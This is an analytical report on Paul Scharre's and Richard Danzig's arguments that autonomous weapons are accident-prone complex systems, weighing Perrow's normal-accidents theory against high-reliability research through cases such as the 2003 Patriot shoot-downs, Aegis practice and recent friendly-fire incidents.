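# Paul Scharre and Richard Danzig on autonomous weapons as accident-prone complex systems

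## The two authors, their three texts and the two theories of accidents

Paul Scharre and Richard Danzig are American defence analysts and former Pentagon officials who have written about whether armed forces can keep control of weapons too complex to test fully. Scharre writes about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets that no person has individually chosen. He argued in 2016, and again in a book in 2018, that such weapons will sometimes fail, and that without a person to stop them the damage could spread far. Danzig, writing more broadly, argued in 2018 that armed forces racing for technological superiority will at times lose control of what they build, whether software, an engineered organism or a weapon. Both arguments bear on an older dispute among researchers who study industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that some systems are bound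 to fail because of the way they are put together. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to organisations that had run such systems for long periods with very few accidents.

Scharre came to the subject as a policy-maker. He led the Defense Department working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy that sets rules under which the United States may build autonomous weapons. When the department reissued the policy eleven years later, Scharre (2023) reviewed the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig was Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001. His 2014 CNAS report on cyber security, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, argued that the United States had come to depend on digital systems it could not secure. He later used that experience as a warning about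 newer technologies.

Scharre wrote the earliest of the three texts, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (February 2016), for defence professionals and left law and ethics aside. He assumed that the weapon does its job lawfully under most conditions, and asked how its risks differ from those of a similar weapon that needs a person's approval. This favourable assumption makes his argument harder to dismiss, because the failures that concern him happen outside the conditions the designers had in mind. In *Army of None*, published in April 2018, he presented the argument to general readers and extended it to crises in which opposing machines react to one another. A month later CNAS published Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018), which covers artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. Danzig wanted the national security community to plan for accidents with some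 of the energy it puts into preparing for attacks.

Scharre uses "loss of control" to mean that a system no longer behaves as its operator intends. Danzig uses it to cover accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which are outcomes that nobody designed and that arise from interactions among many parts or actors.

### Autonomy and human control

Scharre holds that to control a machine that works unattended, the operator must be able to predict what it will do in a given setting, including when it will fail, and to correct it once it does. The operator's ability to correct it depends on their role. With a human in the loop, the machine stops before each attack and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless the person watching it intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. Scharre's everyday example of this last arrangement is a thermostat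 in an empty house, whose owner learns how it behaved only after coming home. A person on the loop can also intervene too late, because the signal takes time to travel or because they need time to understand that something is wrong.

A weapon can steer itself and still not be autonomous in this sense. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft has chosen the target, and the missile only follows it. Other weapons are harder to classify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, pointed out that some can run autonomously although the military fields them as semi-autonomous, that is, with a human in the loop. The label then describes the machine less than it describes a rule of use, which a commander could change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes widening the definition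 beyond drones and munitions to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

Directive 3000.09 sets the American rules. The latest version whose text is public, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and does not ban any class of weapon. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not rule out weapons with no human in the loop. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions. Weapons that fall under the directive's senior review need approval twice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all agree. Before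 fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

These rules may already be out of date. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late July, Tan described the update as still pending. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met it.

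Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". There were exceptions even then, such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles in search of enemy radars, and the war in Ukraine has since made the statement out of date. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), such weapons probably first killed people in about 2024, when a swarm of ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators found that this drone and others like it had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, a cheap Nvidia minicomputer, stored images of the terrain, and code that indicated which kinds of object the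 system would attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The investigators infer that operators sent it towards the gas station and that it then picked its final target, perhaps a propane tank, by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded near its target. None of this shows that the targeting software malfunctioned, and by the Ukrainian account the Russians had deliberately aimed at a gas station in a city. Such weapons remain experimental. Meduza notes that until now the two armies have used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen.

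### Perrow's theory and Three Mile Island

Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He sorted hazardous systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a blunder in one department seldom disrupts another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected it to have normal accidents, in which small failures, most of them harmless alone, interact in ways nobody foresaw. He called these accidents normal because they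 arise from the system's own make-up, though they may be very rare.

Scharre retold the Three Mile Island accident from Perrow's book as the textbook case. Early on 28 March 1979, a seal in the cooling system leaked. Moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps needed to cool the reactor. Automatic safety devices stopped the turbines and started emergency pumps, but the emergency water could not get through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag for a different system covered the control panel light that showed the valve's position. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. That ended the chain reaction, but the core kept giving off heat, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened to let out steam. The relief valve should then have closed, but within thirteen seconds of the start it had stuck open and its indicator light had failed as well.

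The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the one that was stuck open, and a third of the water in the core escaped. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the staff could not tell which instruments to trust. Some of their corrections made things worse. For instance, they cut back the emergency water because a misleading reading made the system look too full. Scharre declined to call this human error, since the operators acted on the best information they had. Nobody died, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

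The delay matters more to his argument than the leak. The operators at Three Mile Island were on the loop, with full power to intervene, but for over two hours they did not know what problem they had to fix. A soldier supervising a complex weapon could be in the same position, with far less time to find the problem.

Scharre concluded from such cases that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems may be unlikely and yet inevitable over a long enough period. If the chance of an accident is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *p* is. Over a century, this chance is about 63 percent if *p* is 1 percent and about 10 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent. By itself, this is a weak sense of "inevitable", since it holds for any activity with a constant risk above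 zero. The substantive claims of the theory are that no design can bring *p* to zero in such systems, and that nobody can estimate *p* well, because the dangerous combinations are the ones nobody has thought of.

The claim that nobody had foreseen these interactions can be challenged even in the standard examples. In September 1977 a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the manufacturer urged that operators elsewhere receive clear instructions, but they had not received them by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Scharre's account of the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima in Japan has a similar weakness. The plant withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami, more than 40 feet high, topped its 30-foot walls and knocked out 12 of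 13 backup generators. Scharre presented this as an unexpected interaction with the environment and said that the organisations behind this and other disasters were not "sloppy or lazy". A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and that the operator and the regulators could have foreseen and prevented it. If that is right, neglected warnings contributed at least as much to these accidents as unforeseeable interactions did.

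### The high-reliability school

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley began to study organisations that had fewer accidents than Perrow's reasoning would predict. They spent time with air traffic controllers, with the Californian utility that runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. They used the term "high-reliability organisation" for one that runs a hazardous system for long periods with very few accidents. The carriers were the most surprising case, because aircraft land and take off within minutes of each other on a small deck among fuel and munitions, and much of the crew is young and soon moves on.

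The researchers reported constant training and a good deal of deliberate overlap, with several people checking the same critical step. In routine work the crew followed rank, but as the pace and danger rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations. People who admitted a mistake could expect thanks. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who later turned such findings into advice for managers, described a "preoccupation with failure" in these organisations, where staff treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, while others would take it as proof that the safeguards work.

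All this evidence comes from fieldwork in organisations that the researchers chose for their good records. It shows that people can run some complex, tightly coupled systems very well for a long time. It is weaker evidence that the practices caused the good records, since organisations with worse records might share many of the same practices.

The two schools disagree most plainly about backups. The Berkeley group held that spare equipment and overlapping duties let an organisation get reliable results from unreliable parts. Perrow answered that each safety device adds parts and connections, which can interact in new ways. The valve that drained the core at Three Mile Island, for example, was a safety device. The schools also disagree about command. Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need drilled obedience to a central plan, because there is no time for discussion, while complex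 systems need people on the spot who improvise, and that no organisation can do both. The Berkeley researchers believed they had watched carrier crews do both, by switching as conditions changed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the record of near misses with American nuclear weapons. He judged Perrow's the better guide, partly because the organisations involved had often misread or hidden their own mistakes.

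The two theories disagree less about whether accidents will happen than the word "inevitable" suggests. La Porte and his colleagues did not claim that the organisations they studied could never fail, and Perrow did not deny that good management lowers the accident rate. A carrier's long clean record is evidence that *p* is small, but *p* can still be above zero. The dispute is over how small an organisation can make *p*, and whether that is small enough when a single accident could kill a great many people. Perrow thought that for some technologies it was not, and recommended that societies give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

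## How an autonomous weapon fails and how far the damage spreads

In his 2016 report, Scharre divided a weapon's risk into how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. A weapon fails in this sense when it attacks something its operator did not mean it to attack. It might hit friendly troops or civilians, or it might hit a lawful target during a crisis in which the operator wanted no shooting.

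Complex systems are more likely to fail. Scharre cited an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines of code, would have some 2,000 errors, though most might never matter. Other failures occur in conditions that testers did not anticipate. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers failed. In war, an enemy may also hack the weapon, feed it false signals or learn its habits well enough to trick it.

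Scharre thought that complex weapons may behave predictably and safely under most conditions. But he worried that as a weapon grows more complex, its operators become less sure which conditions will make it fail, and so cannot keep it out of those conditions.

Scharre defined an autonomous weapon's damage potential as the harm it can do if it fails, before a person can correct it. This depends partly on the weapon's task. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more dangerous than one armed with a taser, and one that targets people threatens civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential also grows with the time between failure and correction, the speed of the attacks, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can cover. Armed forces have to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation, because they run the same software and share its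 flaws. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

### Four anti-radar weapons

To isolate the effect of human control, Scharre compared four weapons that attack enemy radars. He assumed that all four have the same sensor and the same faulty software, which misidentifies friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars.

The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so it is useful only if a pilot fires it at a known or likely radar. A flaw that made it attack wrong objects would do harm only if one lay within that area during those few minutes, and the pilot could then stop firing HARMs. The Harpy stays up for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area, so it is more likely to come across a wrong object. Each Harpy can hit only one object because it destroys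 itself in the attack. Its operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends its controller the details of each target, perhaps with a picture, and waits for approval. If it begins to pick wrong targets, the controller can refuse them, or halt the attacks after the first mistake. The other drone attacks without approval. It could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, during a flight of 8 to 24 hours that might cover thousands of miles.

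The four weapons also leave people different decisions. A pilot with a HARM can consider whether a particular radar stands among houses. A Harpy operator can judge only whether attacking radars anywhere in the area is acceptable. Launching a Harpy is still a decision to use force, because it does not come back. A commander could send the fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, and in effect leave the decision to start a war to its software.

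A simple formula shows how the parts of damage potential combine, though Scharre did not give one. Suppose *N* weapons share a flaw, each carries *m* missiles and fires *r* of them per minute, and a person needs *t* minutes to stop them all. If enough wrong targets are within reach, the weapons will make about *N* × min(*m*, *r* × *t*) wrong attacks.

In an invented example, ten drones carry four missiles each and share the same flaw. If a controller approves attacks one at a time and stops after the first mistake, there is one wrong attack. If each drone fires every five minutes and a supervisor needs ten minutes to halt them, there are 20. If nobody can intervene, there are 40. Suppose the flaw appears in 1 campaign in 100 with the controller, but in only 1 in 1,000 when nobody can intervene. The expected number of wrong attacks per campaign is then 0.01 with the controller and 0.04 when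 nobody can intervene. The drones that nobody can stop therefore make four times as many wrong attacks on average, even though they fail a tenth as often. They would be safer only if they failed less than a fortieth as often.

How much a human controller reduces the worst case depends heavily on how soon they notice the problem. A controller who approves ten wrong attacks before noticing reduces it by a factor of four rather than forty.

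### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Scharre's main military evidence comes from the Patriot, an American ground-based system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 24 March a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and a legitimate target for the battery. The identification friend or foe system, which lets an aircraft identify itself to the radar, should have caught the mistake but failed. Each attack needed a person's approval, but the operator accepted the software's classification and approved this one, and the Patriot missile killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units. The tendency to accept a machine's output without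 checking it is called automation bias.

After that accident, Patriot units kept their systems on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from electromagnetic interference, possibly because the Army had set up its radars in an unusual arrangement. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack. The battery was in auto-fire mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, but the operator either did not know that or had forgotten it. The missile it launched hit a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet and killed the pilot. Army investigators never established why the missile hit the Hornet, but its seeker may have picked up the aircraft because it was nearby.

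Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives a different account of the Hornet case in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018). He says the system mistook the aircraft itself for a ballistic missile and recommended an attack, which the operator approved although other information showed that the aircraft was not a missile. If so, the accident was another case of automation bias, whereas in Scharre's version the operator misunderstood what the machine was about to do. Scharre's account is more detailed and draws partly on correspondence with John Hawley, an Army researcher who studied the Patriot. But it does not fit Scharre's later remark that people were in the loop in both cases, because a battery in auto-fire mode does not wait for approval.

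Scharre presented both cases as normal accidents, but the Tornado case fits Perrow's term poorly because the term covers small failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw. Three safeguards failed one after another, and people had known about at least one of the weaknesses. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the identification system had performed badly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Scharre wrote that the identification failure and the operator's automation bias were preventable. The case seems to belong in Perrow's separate category for accidents in which parts fail in a sequence that designers could anticipate.

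The Hornet case is closer to what Perrow described. Interference produced a false track, and a precaution the units had adopted after the Tornado's loss gave a routine act of preparation the effect of a command to fire. Safety measures can create new ways to fail, as Perrow claimed. But better training on the auto-fire mode might have prevented the accident. According to Scharre, the Army has since corrected the problems behind both accidents, which suggests that it could have corrected some of them earlier.

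### Rare failures and large numbers

Whether two shoot-downs is a high number depends on what one divides it by.

| Two shoot-downs out of | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Patriot engagements | 18 percent | How often a decision to fire killed friendly aircrew |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | About 1 in 20,500 | The average danger of one flight |
| "Millions" of possible observations of friendly aircraft | At most 1 in a million, if there were 2 million or more | How often the whole system failed when it had the chance |

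Army investigators called the 18 percent rate "unacceptable". The Defense Science Board's task force stressed the number of encounters. With 60 batteries in the field and so many aircraft overhead, even a very small chance of error at each encounter could produce a few deaths. The two judgements are compatible because a system can be right almost every time an aircraft passes and still be unreliable on the rare occasions when it reports a target.

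Scharre used the same arithmetic to warn officials about test results. They would probably reject a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of attacking friendly forces each time it meets them. They might accept one with a chance of 1 in 10,000, since 99.99 percent sounds safe. But if that weapon meets friendly forces a million times in a campaign, the expected number of wrong attacks is 100. At least one wrong attack becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 encounters, assuming that each is independent of the others.

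To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. Those trials would also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used.

However, a low rate of mistakes leads to hundreds of deaths only if the weapon stays in service after the first few. In 2003, commanders changed how the Patriots operated after one mistake. Scharre's figure is realistic for failures that happen almost at once, or out of sight, or in a war so desperate that commanders accept them. Otherwise, somebody would probably withdraw the weapon long before deaths reached the hundreds.

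Over a long enough time, failure is also "inevitable" for a weapon with a person in the loop. Autonomous weapons differ, if at all, in how far the damage spreads before someone stops it.

### The person as fail-safe

The people operating the Patriots did not prevent either accident, but Scharre argues that they kept more from following. He uses "fail-safe" to mean something that limits harm once a system has begun to fail, and the Patriot crews could see that something had gone wrong and stop firing. He asks readers to imagine a Patriot that nobody could watch or halt. The odd combination of events behind the Hornet's loss would probably not have recurred, but the misidentification that killed the Tornado's crew could well have, because Patriots in training had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft.

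The record only partly supports this claim, because people did stop the failures from spreading but needed more than one attempt. The day after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, though nobody died. The Hornet was lost eight days after that. The comparison with an unsupervised Patriot is also a thought experiment, since no such system was in use. It is plausible, because a machine that cannot detect that it has hit a friendly aircraft would not stop in response to the mistake.

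A person can sometimes prevent the harm. In April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, an American airman was steering a bomb towards a suspected Serbian radar using a camera in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the bomb into an empty field. Scharre pointed out that the airman was doing three jobs at once: guiding the weapon, judging whether the attack was right, and standing by in case something went wrong. He thought machines could take over the guiding, and often do it better, while people kept the other two jobs.

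Scharre's model for this was C-RAM, which defends American bases against rockets and mortar shells. The system tracks the incoming round and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, and a person then checks the target and presses a button to permit the shot. Scharre compared the person to a circuit breaker in a financial market. The pause for approval loosens the coupling between one attack and the next, so that the system does not repeat a single error until it runs out of ammunition. The approval step adds little more than a delay if the operator approves whatever the system proposes without checking it, as in the Tornado case.

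### Friendly fire since 2024

Later accidents have shown the same weakness. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) traces the accident to a quick series of mistakes on top of rushed training and failing equipment.

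Janes reported that the official causes were too little training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's phrase for crew members stepping in to stop a mistake. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reported that investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reported that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, though the Navy did not blame any single piece of hardware.

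Much as in the Tornado case, the identification system had known faults and a person approved the shot anyway. This supports Scharre's view that people do not reliably prevent such failures. It gives less support to his view that these failures are bound to happen, because the Navy found ordinary faults that it could have fixed. The second aircraft is also a problem for the idea of the fail-safe, because a crew that had misjudged one aircraft came close to destroying another in the same incident.

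The 2026 war with Iran has added more cases, with less information about each. CENTCOM, the command that runs American operations in the region, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, local time. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM did not specify the type of weapon. Press reports citing unnamed officials, summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, attributed all three losses to missiles from a single Kuwaiti F/A-18.

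If those reports are right, a pilot with full control over each shot made the same mistake three times. That is consistent with Scharre's argument, since he claimed only that people are unlikely to repeat an error across a whole army. But the incident shows that the assumption that a person will stop after one wrong attack can be badly wrong, especially when the shots come close together.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM preliminarily found that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake, CBS News reported in *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In *Iran war*, Abraham (2026) counts it among at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the war. The military has not released its full findings on the F-16.

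None of the published accounts involves a weapon that chose its own target with nobody able to intervene. These accidents therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how people fail as a safeguard, but almost none about Scharre's main prediction, that the toll would be higher without people in that role.

### How others received the 2016 report

Press coverage simplified Scharre's position. Markoff (2016) wrote in the New York Times article *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* that such weapons "could be uncontrollable in real-world environments". Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* strengthened "could" to "would likely" and described Scharre's solution as always keeping people "in the loop".

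Scharre preferred to keep a person in the loop wherever that was practical, but he accepted some exceptions. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that can fire unless a person stops them, because a large salvo of missiles arrives too fast for anyone to approve each shot. He thought the risk of these systems tolerable because they guard ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard or nearby, target objects rather than people, and have operators who can physically switch them off. He also allowed that a drone cut off from its controllers might need limited powers to defend itself. He had the most doubts about fully autonomous weapons for attack, whose military value he thought unclear.

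*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), comes closer to Scharre's reasoning. It too applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and concludes that accidents are inevitable. But John Borrie of UNIDIR had commented on Scharre's report, and both men attended the expert meeting that informed the UNIDIR paper, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

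UNIDIR was more sceptical about the remedy, arguing that teams of people and machines would not be enough by themselves to prevent unintended harm. Research in aerospace had found that more automation can increase a person's workload and make it harder for them to understand what the machine is doing. A person in the loop is also a backup, and backups can make a system harder to follow and its users more careless. UNIDIR also doubted that anyone could test autonomous weapons adequately. Google had by then driven its experimental cars more than two million kilometres on real roads and still wanted considerably more testing. It is hard to see how an army could do the equivalent with a weapon that chooses whom to attack.

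Lewis, by contrast, found that the risks people commonly feared from military AI were low in practice. He examined four fears: that AI would destroy humanity, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them, and that they could not tell soldiers from civilians. He argued that the most alarming scenarios require a machine with general, human-like intelligence, which he considered remote, citing one researcher's guess of 50 to 250 years. Progress since 2018 has made that timescale hard to defend. His other argument, which has held up better, was that a weapon operates within a larger process of planning, testing, legal review and rules of engagement, and that people can reduce its risks at each stage before anyone decides to fire.

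Lewis did not refute Scharre, because mass fratricide from a shared flaw was not among the four fears. His own list of neglected dangers overlaps with Scharre's and includes overconfidence in machines and the lack of an operator who could override them. They disagree about how much an organisation can do about such dangers. Lewis pointed to Afghanistan, where analysts studied several hundred incidents that had harmed civilians, commanders changed their tactics in response, and international forces killed fewer civilians. Those forces could learn from one incident at a time, whereas a fleet of weapons with a common flaw might do as much damage as many separate incidents in its first failure, before its owners could learn from it.

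## Whether careful organisations can prevent accidents, and how a "flash war" could start

The US Navy's submarine force, an example Scharre himself raised, is the best evidence against the idea that complex, dangerous systems are bound to have disasters. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure that a submarine keeps the sea out and can surface if it floods. Inspectors check every part that matters for this when the yard installs it and again after each repair. The submarine may not sail until every fault has been corrected or accepted by the proper authority. In 2003 a rear admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Scharre repeated this in *Army of None* in 2018, and no loss at sea has become public since.

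The book's claim that the Navy had gone over half a century without losing a submarine is a slight overstatement. The USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. As Scharre noted in 2016, the Navy had not certified it under SUBSAFE.

Even so, the improvement is too large for luck to explain. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years to 2003, and its chance of losing none would have been less than 2 in a million. Better submarines may explain part of the improvement, since the Navy was replacing diesel boats with nuclear ones in the same years. Fifty-five years without a loss is also consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of about 5 percent a year, or one loss about every 18 years.

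Scharre doubted that armed forces could repeat this success with autonomous weapons. The submarine force is small and unusual even within the American military, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thought it "effectively impossible" to hold every service in every country to the same standard. SUBSAFE also has a narrow aim, and inspectors can test welds and valves in dock, whereas nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation where it might choose the wrong target.

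### Aegis crews and Patriot crews

A closer comparison is Aegis, the computer system that links the radars and weapons on more than 80 American warships. Scharre visited the Aegis training centre in Virginia and contrasted the Navy's crews with the Army's Patriot crews of 2003.

Aegis has four settings, and only one of them, Auto-Special, lets the system fire without further human action. Officers and senior sailors write the rules for each setting months before a deployment, based on the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. On arrival, the crew runs the rules against real air traffic to see whether anything would make the ship fire in peacetime. A key-operated switch cuts power to the weapons during this test. Patriot crews in 2003 had a few modes, whose rules engineers had written years earlier. Scharre says that Aegis automation carries out the captain's intentions, while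 Patriot automation carried out those of its designers.

Aegis and Patriot also differed in who was in charge. Only a ship's captain can activate the Aegis rules or delegate that power in writing. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, had 18 years' experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he commanded one. The officer who made the decision in the first Patriot shoot-down was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

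In a simulation, Galluch's team took under a minute to fire manually and a few seconds in Auto-Special. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key, turned it to allow the shot and turned it back immediately. The team then destroyed one of its own simulated missiles in flight to show that it could still abort a shot after firing.

The Navy learned this caution from an accident. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner during a gun battle with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter that had taken off from the same airport. Scharre thought more automation might have helped, because the airliner was on a commercial route and sending the right identification signal, and an automated system with well-written rules would not have fired at it.

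Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened on an Aegis ship in nearly thirty years. But in December 2024 the crew of the USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Scharre had qualified his praise with "at least during peacetime", and the Gettysburg was in combat, so the accident is consistent with his caution. It also suggests that a community can lose good habits, since the Navy's investigators blamed poor training and cohesion.

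### What supervising a machine demands

John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot shoot-downs, explained why the Army found the Navy's example hard to follow. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Its automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision.

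Hawley argued that more automation often requires more training, though many officials assume it requires less. He concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. An operator who only supervises has to know how the machine produces its results to recognise a wrong one, but gets little practice because the machine does the routine work. The operator also has to stay alert while nothing happens, a job an Army general described as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Simulators help only partly, because the situations that most need a skilled person are the hardest to simulate.

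By contrast, the Army reduced both the experience of Patriot crews and their training after the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the remaining training consisted of "rote drills", which made the operators as inflexible as the software. Hawley told Scharre that the Army judged commanders partly by how many trained crews they kept ready, which discouraged them from setting harder tests. The Army changed its training after 2003 and taught crews to question the machine, but by 2017 it had not made the courses much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script.

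Hawley called the shoot-downs normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but some of his own evidence counts against this. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper in which, according to a member of the 2003 investigation, he predicted everything that happened. Hawley thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error such systems will produce, though not when or how often. If he is right, these accidents were likely more because the Army ignored advice than because failures combined in a way nobody could have imagined.

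### Why war is harder

Scharre accepted that better habits might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but gave three reasons why high reliability would be unlikely with fully autonomous weapons in war.

Reliable organisations learn from daily practice, but armed forces spend most of their time at peace. The Vincennes crew had not regularly dealt with airliners and fighters leaving the same airport during a gun battle. This argument is strongest at the start of a war, because a long war gives crews plenty of practice, though they may have accidents early on while they learn.

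In war, an enemy also tries to make the system fail, whereas the people who run a power plant may cut corners but don't want a meltdown.

Lastly, once a fully autonomous weapon is on its way, the people who would notice trouble and improvise are absent. Scharre wrote that safety would then depend on the machine being highly reliable by itself, and he saw no precedent for that. This seems right for a single flight, but between flights the organisation can still study what happened, change the software or ground the weapon. The argument therefore matters most for weapons that can do great harm in a single flight.

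### Two replies from engineers

The computer scientist Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, concluded from Scharre's *Army of None* that only a high-reliability organisation can use autonomous weapons safely. That is more hopeful than the book, in which Scharre doubted that such an organisation could help once the weapon was operating on its own.

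Dietterich wanted engineers to build the habits of these organisations into the machines. An AI system would monitor itself and its human team for anomalies and near misses, combine several different models so that one model's flaw would not determine the outcome, and pass hard cases to the right person. It could also halt operations if the team became overconfident or inattentive. Perrow's objection to safety devices applies here, because a monitor that can switch off an air defence system adds a new way for the defence to fail, perhaps during an attack.

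His more useful proposal is that AI should not be deployed where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. He illustrated this with police face recognition. In 15 deployments, the South Wales police caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Officers could cope with that if they had time to check each alarm, but not during a confrontation with someone believed to be armed. By the same standard, a weapon should not be deployed if nobody has time to check its mistakes.

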